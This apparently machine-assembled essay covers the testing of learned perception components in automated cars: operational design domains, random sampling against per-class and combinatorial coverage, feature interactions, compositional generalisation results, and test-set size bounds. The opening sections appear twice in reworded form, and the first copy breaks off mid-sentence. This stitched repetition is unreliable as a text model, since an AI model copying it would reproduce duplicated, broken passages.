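# Random sampling and per-class coverage in the testing of learned perception components

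## What a test set for a perception component has to show

A perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about the scene, for example that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb eleven metres ahead. In an automated car, the data typically come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The usual output is a list of objects, with one entry for each nearby road user, which the software that plans the car's path works from (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). The component may get this list wrong by estimating a cyclist's speed too low, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist, reporting an object that isn't there, or missing a person.

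Most such components learn from examples. People mark the pedestrians in many images, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match as many of those marks as possible. No programmer writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that when a trained network fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to repair, as there would be in ordinary software, and that some wrong answers will always remain. Someone therefore has to show, before the car goes on the road, that the component is good enough despite these errors. Much of the evidence comes from a test set, a collection of images with known right answers, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the images were selected.

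### The missing specification

Safety engineering normally starts from a specification, a written statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety against malfunctions, assumes that one exists. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tried to write one for "pedestrian". An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden. "Less than 8 feet tall" covers almost everybody but also includes dogs and litter bins. The first rule has a more basic problem too, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. A requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres cannot be made precise, whereas a requirement to detect any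 obstacle within 10 metres can, and Salay and Czarnecki would have engineers program that one in the ordinary way.

They also calculated that about half of the testing methods ISO 26262 recommends, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, become unusable without a specification. Practitioners seem to have accepted this. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) found precise specifications for every driving function hard to achieve, and described high-level measures such as safety and traffic comfort in their place.

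Could the training images stand in for the missing document? *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats them as an implicit specification, though an imprecise one. Salay and Czarnecki reject the substitution, I think rightly

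## What a test set for a perception component has to show

A perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about the scene, for example that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb eleven metres ahead. In an automated car, the data typically come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual output as a list of objects, with an entry for each road user nearby. The software that plans the car's path works from this list. The component may get the list wrong by underestimating a cyclist's speed, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist, reporting an object that isn't there, or missing a person.

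Perception components typically learn from examples. People mark the pedestrians in a large number of images, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match as many of those marks as possible. No programmer writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. In ordinary software, a failed test leads to a faulty line of code, but Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that a trained network has no such line to repair and that some wrong answers will always remain. Before the car goes on the road, someone has to show that the component is good enough despite these errors. Much of the evidence comes from a test set, a collection of images with known right answers, and the value of that evidence depends on how the images were selected.

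### The missing specification

Safety engineering normally starts from a specification, a written statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety against malfunctions, assumes that one exists. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) use "pedestrian" to show how hard a specification can be to write. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. The rule "less than 8 feet tall" covers almost everyone but also includes dogs and litter bins. The first rule also depends on terms such as "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. No complete specification exists for detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres, although engineers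 can state precisely what it means to detect any obstacle within that distance. Salay and Czarnecki would have them program the obstacle detector in the ordinary way.

The same report estimates that about half of the testing methods ISO 26262 recommends, weighted by the strength of the recommendation, become unusable without a specification. Practitioners work around the missing specification. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) thought precise specifications for every driving function were hard to achieve, and described high-level measures such as safety and traffic comfort instead.

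*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training images as an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers inputs that nobody has collected yet, whereas a training set covers only its own contents and may not even resemble other inputs. People can, however, specify what the data should contain, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already proposed. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, go furthest and suggest treating the test data themselves as the requirements specification, which would mean that anything missing from the test set is also missing from the requirements.

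Common practice is much more casual. Developers gather images, hold some back, train the component on the rest and report the share of held-back images it gets right. Holding images back matters because a network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones. But the training and test images come from the same source, and Kuwajima and colleagues note that developers either do not know how these images relate to real operating conditions or assume the two are similar. Operating conditions also change, so a test set that once matched them may stop doing so.

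### Describing the conditions of use

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it is meant to work. ISO 34503 (2023) includes both static attributes, such as road layout, and dynamic ones, such as traffic. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to state these conditions: the geographic limits, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

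A description in prose is too loose to check images against, so testers break it down into features and values. A feature here is a property of a scene or object that people can name, such as weather or clothing. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for patterns inside a network.) A value is one of the settings a feature can take, such as "night" for time of day. The domain model is the list of features and values, together with the combinations that testers exclude as impossible or out of scope.

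For example, the 2020 paper *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the German supplier Bosch, describes a small domain model. Its scene is based on the European car-safety tests for vulnerable road users, the people outside a car whom a collision endangers most. A child walks across the road against the rules, at an intersection with traffic lights, in front of an approaching car. The intersection is fixed, and ten features vary.

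| Feature | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | morning, day, evening, night | 4 |
| Haze or fog | no, yes | 2 |
| Street condition | dry, wet, icy and two others | 5 |
| Sky | cloudy, clear and one other | 3 |
| Rain | no, yes | 2 |
| Reflection on road | no, yes | 2 |
| Shadow on road | no, yes | 2 |
| Type of road user | adult, child | 2 |
| Pose of road user | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist | 3 |
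| Contrast to background | low, high | 2 |

A state is a choice of one value for each of the ten features, and multiplying the number of possible values for each feature gives 11,520 states. Each state is an abstract description that many different images could fit, and somebody still has to photograph or simulate a scene that matches it.

A t-way combination fixes the values of t features and leaves the rest open. A 2-way combination is a pair, such as night with fog. Time of day has four values and fog has two, so together they allow 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Across all 45 ways to choose two of the ten features, there are 323 pairs. The total can be checked from the number of values each feature has. These numbers sum to 27 and their squares sum to 83, which gives (27² − 83) / 2 = 323.

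Exclusions then remove combinations from the model. Gladisch and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a wet or icy street always shows reflections. This rules out only two pairs, wet without reflection and icy without reflection, and leaves 321. But it rules out 2,304 states and leaves 9,216, because two of the five street conditions lose half of their states.

The example is small by the field's standards. A model of roads and lanes in the same paper has fifteen features and about 1.8 trillion states. The example is also incomplete, since a person in a wheelchair fits none of its three poses. Every domain model has such gaps, because people write it from what they already know about the domain.

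The model contains no information about how often each condition occurs. This requires the operational distribution, which gives each condition's share of real use. Kuwajima and colleagues give an invented example with two features: fine days make up 40 percent of operation, fine nights 30 percent, rainy days 20 percent and rainy nights 10 percent. Knowing only that it rains 30 percent of the time and is night 40 percent of the time would not be enough to derive these shares, because rain and night are not independent in the example. If they were, rainy nights would make up 12 percent of operation instead of 10 percent.

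### Two questions for one test set

People expect a test set to show both how often the component will fail in use and whether the testers have tried every relevant condition. A test set that is good for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for the other.

The failure rate has an exact definition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write it for discrete inputs as

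λ = Σ Op(x) · I(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input in operation, and I(x) is 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. In words, one adds up the operational probabilities of all the inputs on which the component fails. Nobody can run every possible image, so testers estimate λ from a sample. Each image counts as a trial that the component passes or fails. For small failure rates Wiesbrock gives the interval p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures, n the number of images and z a constant that depends on the confidence wanted, 1.96 for 95 percent. If a component fails on 20 of 20,000 images, the estimate is 1 failure in 1,000, and the interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44 in 1,000. Halving its width takes four times as many images.

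A guarantee of this kind is a bound with a stated confidence. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) works one out for a component that recognises stop signs. The target is to show with 99.99 percent confidence that the component misses at most 2 signs in 1,000. The test set holds 100,000 images of stop signs on German public streets. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average but might miss fewer by luck, so a component passes the test only if it misses fewer than 149.

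This reasoning holds only if the images come from the operational distribution and are independent of one another. Successive frames of one video are not independent. Zhao and colleagues observe that ordinary accuracy testing also relies on the first assumption, which testers usually don't check.

Testers need a different kind of guarantee to show that they have tried every relevant condition. It consists of a list of combinations of conditions, with at least one test image for each. It has no confidence level, because each combination either has a test image or doesn't. How often a combination occurs is also irrelevant. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that a statistical model of how conditions occur together does not help meet a rule that requires every combination, however unlikely. The guarantee covers only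 the conditions in the domain model. It also shows only that each combination was tried, because a component that passes one foggy night image may fail the next.

A dark-clothed child in fog at night illustrates the difference. In the Bosch model this is roughly the 4-way combination of child, low contrast, fog and night, which appears in 360 of the 11,520 states, or 1 in 32. This is a share of the states in the table, so it doesn't indicate how often a driver meets such a child. If the combination makes up one in 100,000 encounters with people on the road and the component misses the child every time, these misses add 0.00001 to the overall failure rate, which is 1/200 of the limit in the stop-sign example. A component could therefore meet a limit of that size and still fail in every one of these encounters.

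It is just as easy to mistake full coverage for evidence of a low failure rate. Gladisch and colleagues' software found 21 test cases that together contain all 321 permitted pairs. Passing all 21 shows that a component has been tested on every pair, but it provides very little information about the failure rate. Passing 21 randomly drawn images would not rule out a failure rate of 13 percent at 95 percent confidence, and these cases were not drawn at random, so they cannot support even that bound.

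Researchers disagree about whether individual tests or aggregate results matter more. Gladisch and colleagues write that they care about each individual test and not about an aggregate result. Wiesbrock holds that a single failure proves little, that one error in 10,000 cases may be quite acceptable, and that only a statistical evaluation can establish quality. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, object that searching for failures without regard to operation may use limited testing effort on inputs that almost never occur. This objection is strong if the aim is to lower the failure rate, but weaker where a rare failure can kill someone. Kuwajima and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more than the average for safety-critical systems.

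In practice, one test set often has to serve both purposes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects test data for learned components to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness concerns which conditions the data include, and representativeness concerns their proportions. Heinzemann concludes in *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* that such testing needs several test sets, each with its own purpose.

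Two simpler practices are common. One is random sampling, in which testers draw images by chance from the data they already have or, better, from the operational distribution. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the rationale that such draws support probabilistic conclusions about reliability after deployment. The other is per-class coverage, which requires every object class, such as pedestrian, car or traffic sign, to appear in the test set at least once or some fixed number of times. The AEV Autonomous Driving Dataset, a public collection of street images, would satisfy the weakest form of this rule, because each of the 38 labels occurs at least once in the 10,557 images that Gladisch and colleagues analysed.

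## What a feature interaction is and why learned components have them

Two features interact when the effect of one on the failure rate depends on the value of the other. Take time of day and clothing. If darkness adds 2 percentage points to a pedestrian detector's miss rate whatever people are wearing, the two features don't interact. If it adds nothing for people in light clothes and 39 points for people in dark ones, they do. With r for the miss rate under given conditions, the size of the interaction is

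I = (r(night, dark) − r(day, dark)) − (r(night, light) − r(day, light)).

The interaction I is the effect of night on people in dark clothes minus its effect on people in light clothes. It is zero when the effects of the two features are additive.

Whether two features interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of people in light clothes by day, 2 percent if it is night or the clothes are dark, and 4 percent if both are true. Each condition doubles the miss rate, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale, but the two conditions together add 3 percentage points, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. Percentage points suit safety work better because they translate directly into people missed. Three features interact when the interaction between two of them changes with the value of the third, and the definition extends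 in the same way to t features.

### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of all test images are taken at night and a fifth show a pedestrian in dark clothes, independently of each other. The detector misses 40 percent of pedestrians in dark clothes at night and 1 percent of all other pedestrians. In 10,000 images with one pedestrian each, the expected results are as follows.

| Condition | Images | Misses | Miss rate |
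|---|---|---|---|
| Day, light clothes | 6,400 | 64 | 1% |
| Day, dark clothes | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| Night, light clothes | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| Night, dark clothes | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All images | 10,000 | 256 | 2.56% |

The overall miss rate of 2.56 percent looks tolerable, although images that combine night and dark clothes account for 160 of the 256 misses. Testers often break results down by one feature at a time. The 2,000 night images contain 176 misses, or 8.8 percent, and so do the 2,000 images with dark clothes. Both rates are high enough to cause concern, but they can lead a developer to the wrong repair. A developer who concludes that night is the problem may collect more night images at random, and four in five of those will show people in light clothes, whom the detector already finds 99 times in 100.

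A careful analyst could learn more from the same figures. The misses in the two groups add up to 352, but the whole test set has only 256, so at least 96 misses must belong to both groups. The miss rate for the pair is therefore at least 96 in 400, or 24 percent. This inference works because the example is simple and the effect is large.

With a third condition, the single-feature miss rates no longer prove that any combination is especially bad. Suppose fog also occurs in a fifth of images, independently, and the detector misses 40 percent only when night, dark clothes and fog coincide, which happens in 0.8 percent of images. The overall miss rate is then 1.31 percent. It is 2.56 percent for images with any given feature, 8.8 percent for any given pair, and 40 percent for all three. Each further condition weakens the signal again and makes the combination harder to reach by random sampling.

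### Rare features and correlated features

A detector can fail often on a rare feature without any interaction. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and the detector misses 40 percent of wheelchair users by day and by night, in any clothes, the results for wheelchair users show the full 40 percent. Testers need enough images of wheelchair users, but they don't need to look for combinations. The conditions that make up an interaction can also each be common, as night and dark clothes are in the example, where even the pair appears in one image in 25.

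Correlation between features concerns only how often they occur together, but it can still make test results misleading. Suppose that clothing has no effect and that the detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians at night and 1 percent by day. Night again makes up a fifth of the images, but people now wear dark clothes in 60 percent of the night images and only 10 percent of the day images. The miss rate is then 6.4 percent for dark clothes and 1.9 percent for light ones. Dark clothes seem to more than triple the risk, but only because they are more common at night. Breaking the results down by both features at once shows that clothing has no effect, since dark and light clothes then have the same miss rate at any given time of day.

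### How training produces interactions

Some interactions come from the scene. A dark coat on an unlit road leaves little contrast in the image, and a human driver has trouble with it too. Others come from training and can arise even when the image contains all the information the component needs.

Training rewards any pattern that reproduces the image labels. If nearly all pedestrians in the night images wear light clothes, "bright upright shape on a dark background" is a good enough rule for finding people at night. The network may also have learned from the day images to find people in dark clothes, but nothing in training forces it to apply that knowledge at night. A correlation in the training data can therefore turn into an interaction in the failure rate.

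Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe exactly what a network would need in order to avoid this. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, a vector, and its last layer reads the answer from that vector. Suppose that the vector for a combination is always the sum of one vector per value, so that "dark clothes at night" is the vector for dark clothes plus the vector for night. Then

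v(dark, night) = v(dark, day) + v(light, night) − v(light, day).

All three terms on the right belong to combinations in the training data, so the last layer can handle the missing combination without an example of it. For two properties with n values each, Uselis and colleagues prove that it is enough for the training data to include each value in two combinations. The proof assumes perfectly additive vectors that are as independent of one another as possible, and they concede that this independence can fail as the number of values grows. A real network may instead store separate patterns for the combinations it was trained on, in which case it will do very well on those but may fail on the rest.

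### The car experiment

*When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports an early controlled test of whether a network that had seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side would recognise the first model from the side. The researchers rendered 15,000 street scenes with five car models and divided the viewing angles into five ranges, giving 25 combinations of model and viewing range. They repeated the experiment on photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and on handwritten digits in varying positions and sizes.

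In each dataset, Madan and colleagues held out some combinations of object type and viewpoint for testing, so that every type and every viewpoint occurred in exactly one held-out combination. They then trained networks on a growing share of the other combinations while keeping the number of images fixed, at 3,400 for the rendered cars and 70,000 for the toys. They had set these numbers by adding images until accuracy on the held-out combinations stopped improving.

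When the training set covered more combinations with the same number of images, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell a little, because each combination had fewer training images. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the viewpoints closest to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant ones, so the gain did not come merely from adding closer viewpoints.

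They also compared a single network that identified both the car model and the viewpoint with a pair of separate networks, one for each task. On familiar combinations the shared network did as well as the separate ones or slightly better, but on unseen combinations the separate networks did much better, even when they had an eighth as many artificial neurons. A developer who followed ordinary practice and compared the designs on held-back images of familiar combinations would therefore have seen no difference or preferred the shared network, which performs worse on new combinations.

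The networks in this experiment were small by today's standards, and Madan and colleagues trained them from scratch. They list scenes with several objects and objects that change shape among the cases they left open, and a child walking in a street involves both. Their result shows how an interaction can arise from gaps in the training data, but not how large the effect is in a current perception component.

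### Later tests and pretrained models

Later experiments measured how much the difficulty depends on what a model has seen in training. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets whose labels consist of several properties, such as size, shape and colour. They varied how many properties a test image could share with the most similar training image. When the test images contained property values that had never appeared in training, every model failed. When the full combination of values had appeared, almost every model was perfect. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared properties. A small blue cube is easier to recognise if the training images included small blue balls and small red cubes than if they included only one small object and one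 blue one.

If this carries over to street scenes, a missing combination of four conditions should do less harm when the training data contain pairs and triples of those conditions. A training set with no dark-clothed child in fog at night would be less worrying if it had many dark-clothed children at night and many children in fog.

An entirely new value is a harder case, which Luo and Müller (2025) measured in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*. They trained four networks on about 185,000 rendered images each, varying the range of viewpoints between networks. The network that saw every object from one fixed viewpoint was 99.3 percent accurate from that viewpoint and 15.6 percent accurate from unfamiliar ones. A network trained on a wide but limited range reached 62.2 percent on unfamiliar viewpoints. These figures concern new values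 of a single feature, so they don't measure interaction. But they are consistent with Madan and colleagues' finding that the variety of the training images can matter more than their number.

Uselis and colleagues tested this directly for combinations. In their basic setting, two properties such as digit and colour have three values each, and the network is trained on two of the three combinations for each value. Accuracy on familiar combinations was close to 100 percent. On the missing ones, accuracy in recognising digits fell by around 78 percent. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by between 3 and 17 percent, so a component may recognise one property of an unfamiliar combination well and another badly. In a harder setting, with only one combination per value, they increased the number of images fourfold, and accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by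 60 to 80 percent.

Adding combinations worked much better. With fewer than a tenth of all combinations in training, accuracy on the remaining combinations was no better than guessing. With a quarter to three quarters, it reached 60 to 80 percent, and above three quarters it exceeded 90 percent on most datasets. The vectors became nearly additive only in this last range. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues deliberately chose each network's version by its test results, to show the networks at their best. A developer can't choose a network this way for unknown combinations on the road.

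Large pretrained models, which learn from a huge image collection before anyone adapts them to a task, do better. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. They left the models unchanged and trained a small classifier on top. All of the models beat the network trained from scratch, but none was perfect, and all improved as the classifier saw more combinations. CLIP was best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes.

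Even a very large dataset can have gaps. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a tiny seat or a melted apple.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tested CLIP on real images with combinations of objects that never occurred together in the model's training data. How often each object had occurred on its own accurately predicted CLIP's performance on these images, and the paper concluded that CLIP can recombine familiar objects without difficulty. If so, much of the apparent trouble with new combinations is really trouble with rare objects, and more balanced training data would help. This is encouraging for scenes with an unusual mix of road users. It is less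 clear what it means for a dark-clothed child in fog, where the conditions change how one object looks rather than just adding a second object.

For properties of a single object, the results depend on the model. The 2025 study *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* tested pairs of colour and shape in images with one object. CLIP, after further training on the task, scored 95.3 percent on familiar pairs and 93.6 percent on unseen ones. ViLT, another model that combines images with text, fell from 95.9 to 63.5 percent. The two models would have scored about the same on a test restricted to familiar pairs.

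*DIFFCZSL* (2026) starts from the premise that models remain biased towards the pairs they saw in training. It suggests that CLIP may match a picture to a phrase by finding separate evidence for the adjective and for the noun, without representing how one changes the appearance of the other. Other researchers are changing the design of the networks. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares ordinary image models with ones that represent each object separately. Camposampiero and colleagues (2026) return to the idea of using separate networks for separate properties. In its full form, this adds about 600 percent to the number of parameters, while their design adds 16 percent and improves accuracy by 23 percent over their baselines.

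Most of these experiments use coloured shapes, digits or rendered objects, and they usually remove a combination from training altogether. In the training data for a real car, a dangerous combination is more likely to be scarce than absent. So although the experiments give good reason to test combinations separately, their results don't predict the miss rate of a particular pedestrian detector.

### The six-factor claim

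If a failure could depend on any number of conditions at once, testers would not know how large a combination to test. Studies of ordinary software by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest a limit. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) describes how they reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each software failure. For example, a program that fails only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 has a two-factor fault. Of the faults they reviewed, 65 percent involved a single factor, and 96 percent involved one or two.

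NIST and others later collected failures from web browsers and servers, database systems, network security software and other programs. The share of single-factor faults varied widely between them, but no failure needed more than six factors. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page last updated in June 2026, makes the slightly weaker claim that all or nearly all failures involve at most six. It concludes that tests of all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance. Covering arrays, compact sets of tests that contain every such combination, make this feasible for some programs.

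The data support the claim for the kinds of software they come from, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs ten conditions at once would rarely cause a failure in use, so its absence from the records is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Kuhn observes that programs with more testing or more users show fewer single-factor failures, because testers and users have already found the easy ones.

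The limit may not apply to neural networks. None of the collections that Kuhn lists comes from one, and there is good reason to expect a difference. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the conditions that lead to a particular result, and few programmers write a rule with seven conditions. Nobody writes such conditions for a neural network, so programming habits can't limit their number.

The failures also differ in how consistently they occur. The pressure-and-volume fault occurs whenever its two conditions hold, and only then, whereas the detector in the worked example misses 40 percent of people in dark clothes at night. Something else about the images must determine which people it misses, perhaps the pose, the distance or a street lamp, and each of these could count as a further factor.

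The number of factors in a failure also depends on how testers describe the input. A program that receives pressure and volume as separate inputs has its factors already defined, whereas a perception component receives pixels, and people decide afterwards how to describe them. The small domain model from Bosch has a single feature for contrast with the background. A tester who uses it may record a one-factor failure where another tester would record three factors (dark clothing, night and an unlit road). The rule that six factors are enough therefore has no definite meaning for a perception component until someone has fixed the domain model.

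Kuhn gives one example with learned image classifiers. One model was trained to recognise aircraft on 21,151 satellite images from Southern California, and another on 10,849 from Northern California. The southern model did worse on the northern images despite its larger training set, while the northern model showed no drop on the southern images. Analysts described the images by twelve features with three values each and compared the pairs of feature values in the two sets. Of the pairs in the northern set, 12 percent never occurred in the southern set, whereas only 2 percent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. The southern model therefore met more unfamiliar pairs in the other region's images than the northern model did.

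This fits the experiments on unseen combinations, but it is a single comparison between two regions that may differ in other ways, and Kuhn writes that the link to accuracy needs much more study. It also isn't evidence for or against the number six, which is a guess about where to stop until there are data to test it. Getting those data would mean taking many failures of a network, changing one condition at a time in a simulator, and counting how many of the changes make each failure disappear.

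### The 2016 Tesla crash

NIST's best-known example from the road is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing the road. NIST attributes the crash to "a very rare four-factor combination" of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

This reading draws on a statement from Tesla, which Kuhn quotes in part. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against the bright sky, so the brake was not applied. It mentions the trailer's height and its position across the road to explain how the car then passed underneath. These details help explain why the collision was so severe, but Tesla doesn't give them as reasons why the system missed the truck. By Tesla's account, then, the failure of perception involved two factors, the white trailer and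 the bright sky.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, concluded in September 2017 that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, caused by his overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed that driver to stop paying attention for long periods. The NTSB also found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one.

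If that is right, the crossing truck may have been enough on its own, and the system might have missed a dark truck under a grey sky just as easily. The crash did need several things to go wrong at once, but two of the most important were the actions of the two drivers, which are not image features. Establishing a four-way interaction would require showing that the four conditions together raise the miss rate by more than their individual, pairwise and three-way effects can explain. That would take repeated trials with darker trucks, duller skies, lower trailers and other angles.

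## How many random images it takes to reach a rare combination

Suppose testers draw n images independently from the operational distribution and the component fails on k of them. Then k/n is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate λ, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test would approach λ. This holds however many features a scene has and however strongly they interact, and it requires no domain model.

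Random images can also contain things that nobody thought to list. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that no one can specify an ODD in arbitrary detail, so data collection should allow for details that appear by chance. A large enough random sample of street images will include some wheelchair users, whom the Bosch model leaves out.

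The confidence bound is simplest when the component makes no mistakes in the test. A component with true failure rate λ passes n independent images with probability (1 − λ)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for λ gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 images without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that λ is below 1 in 1,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general form. A test without failures needs at least −ln(α)/p trials to show with confidence 1 − α that a failure probability is below p. The factor −ln(α) is 3.0 for 95 percent confidence and 9.2 for 99.99 percent.

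The bound applies to the average over all the inputs the component receives. A bound for one combination of conditions depends only on the images that contain that combination, and there may be very few of them.

### Waiting for one combination

Let p be the probability that a random image contains a given combination. The chance that n independent images all miss it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If each random image has probability p of containing the combination, the first example takes 1/p images on average, but testers still have a 37 percent chance of finding none in that many images. For a 95 percent chance of at least one, they need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) images, or about 3/p.

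Suppose night, fog, a child, dark clothes and a parked car that hides part of the body each occur in a tenth of all images, independently of one another. All five occur together with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so it takes about 300,000 random images to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one that shows them all.

Passing on a single image is weak evidence, because a detector that misses 40 percent of people under these conditions will still pass 60 percent of the time. To show at 95 percent confidence that the failure rate inside the combination is below 1 percent, testers need 299 examples without a failure, the smallest m for which 0.99^m is at most 0.05. At one example per 100,000 images, collecting all 299 takes about 30 million random images on average, and nearly 33 million for a 95 percent chance of success. If the component fails on one of the examples, testers need 473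 examples, or about 47 million images on average.

| Conditions, each at 10% | Probability of the combination | Images for a 95% chance of one example | Images for 299 examples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 2,990 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 299,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30 million |

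Finding a failure takes fewer images than ruling one out. If the detector misses 40 percent of people in the five-condition case, the probability that a random image shows the case and produces a miss is 0.000004, so about 750,000 images give a 95 percent chance of at least one such miss. If the detector also fails on 1 percent of all other images, someone then has to notice that miss among some 7,500 others, with nothing to mark it as part of a pattern.

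All these figures assume purely random collection. Testers who deliberately collect images on foggy nights, and correct for this when they compute the overall rate, need far fewer images, but they have to know beforehand that fog and night matter.

### Reaching every combination at once

A test set usually has to contain many combinations. If there are M of them, with probabilities p₁ to p_M, the expected number missing from n independent images is

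(1 − p₁)^n + (1 − p₂)^n + … + (1 − p_M)^n.

The sum is correct even though combinations overlap, because expected values add up whether or not the events depend on one another. It also limits the risk of an incomplete set, since the chance that at least one combination is missing can't exceed the expected number missing. Write p_min for the probability of the rarest combination. Each term is then at most e^(−p_min·n), and the whole sum at most M times that. So

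n = ln(M/d) / p_min

images are enough to cover all M combinations with probability at least 1 − d.

The required number of images grows only logarithmically with the number of combinations. With d at 5 percent, going from a hundred combinations to a million multiplies it by about 2.2, if the rarest combination stays equally rare. Making the rarest combination ten times rarer increases the required number tenfold.

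Working out how many random draws it takes to see every type at least once is called the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets at random until they own every picture in a series. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues applied it to recorded driving in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), to decide when the recordings contain every type of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They added one hypothetical, unseen type to the known ones, assigned it a probability, and simulated random draws until every type had turned up.

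With 15 known types and a hypothetical one at 1 in 1,000, rarer than all the others, 2,991 draws were enough in 95 percent of the simulations. With 45 known types, the number was 3,001. The formula for the hypothetical type alone gives 2,995, so the common types hardly affect the result. Having several rare types increases the number of draws needed. When fifteen types had probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, the simulation needed 46,007 draws, about 50 percent more than a single type at 1 in 10,000 would need.

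Hauer and colleagues propose to stop collecting once the number of recordings exceeds the computed requirement and no new type has appeared. In one of their examples, 50,000 recorded scenarios exceed a requirement of 46,561, and they conclude that there is a 99 percent probability that no undiscovered type has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more. Strictly, the 99 percent is the chance that the recordings would have contained such a type if there were one. Three of the four distributions in the paper are invented, so the experiments test the method rather than measure the variety of real traffic. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the same kind of simulation for highway driving.

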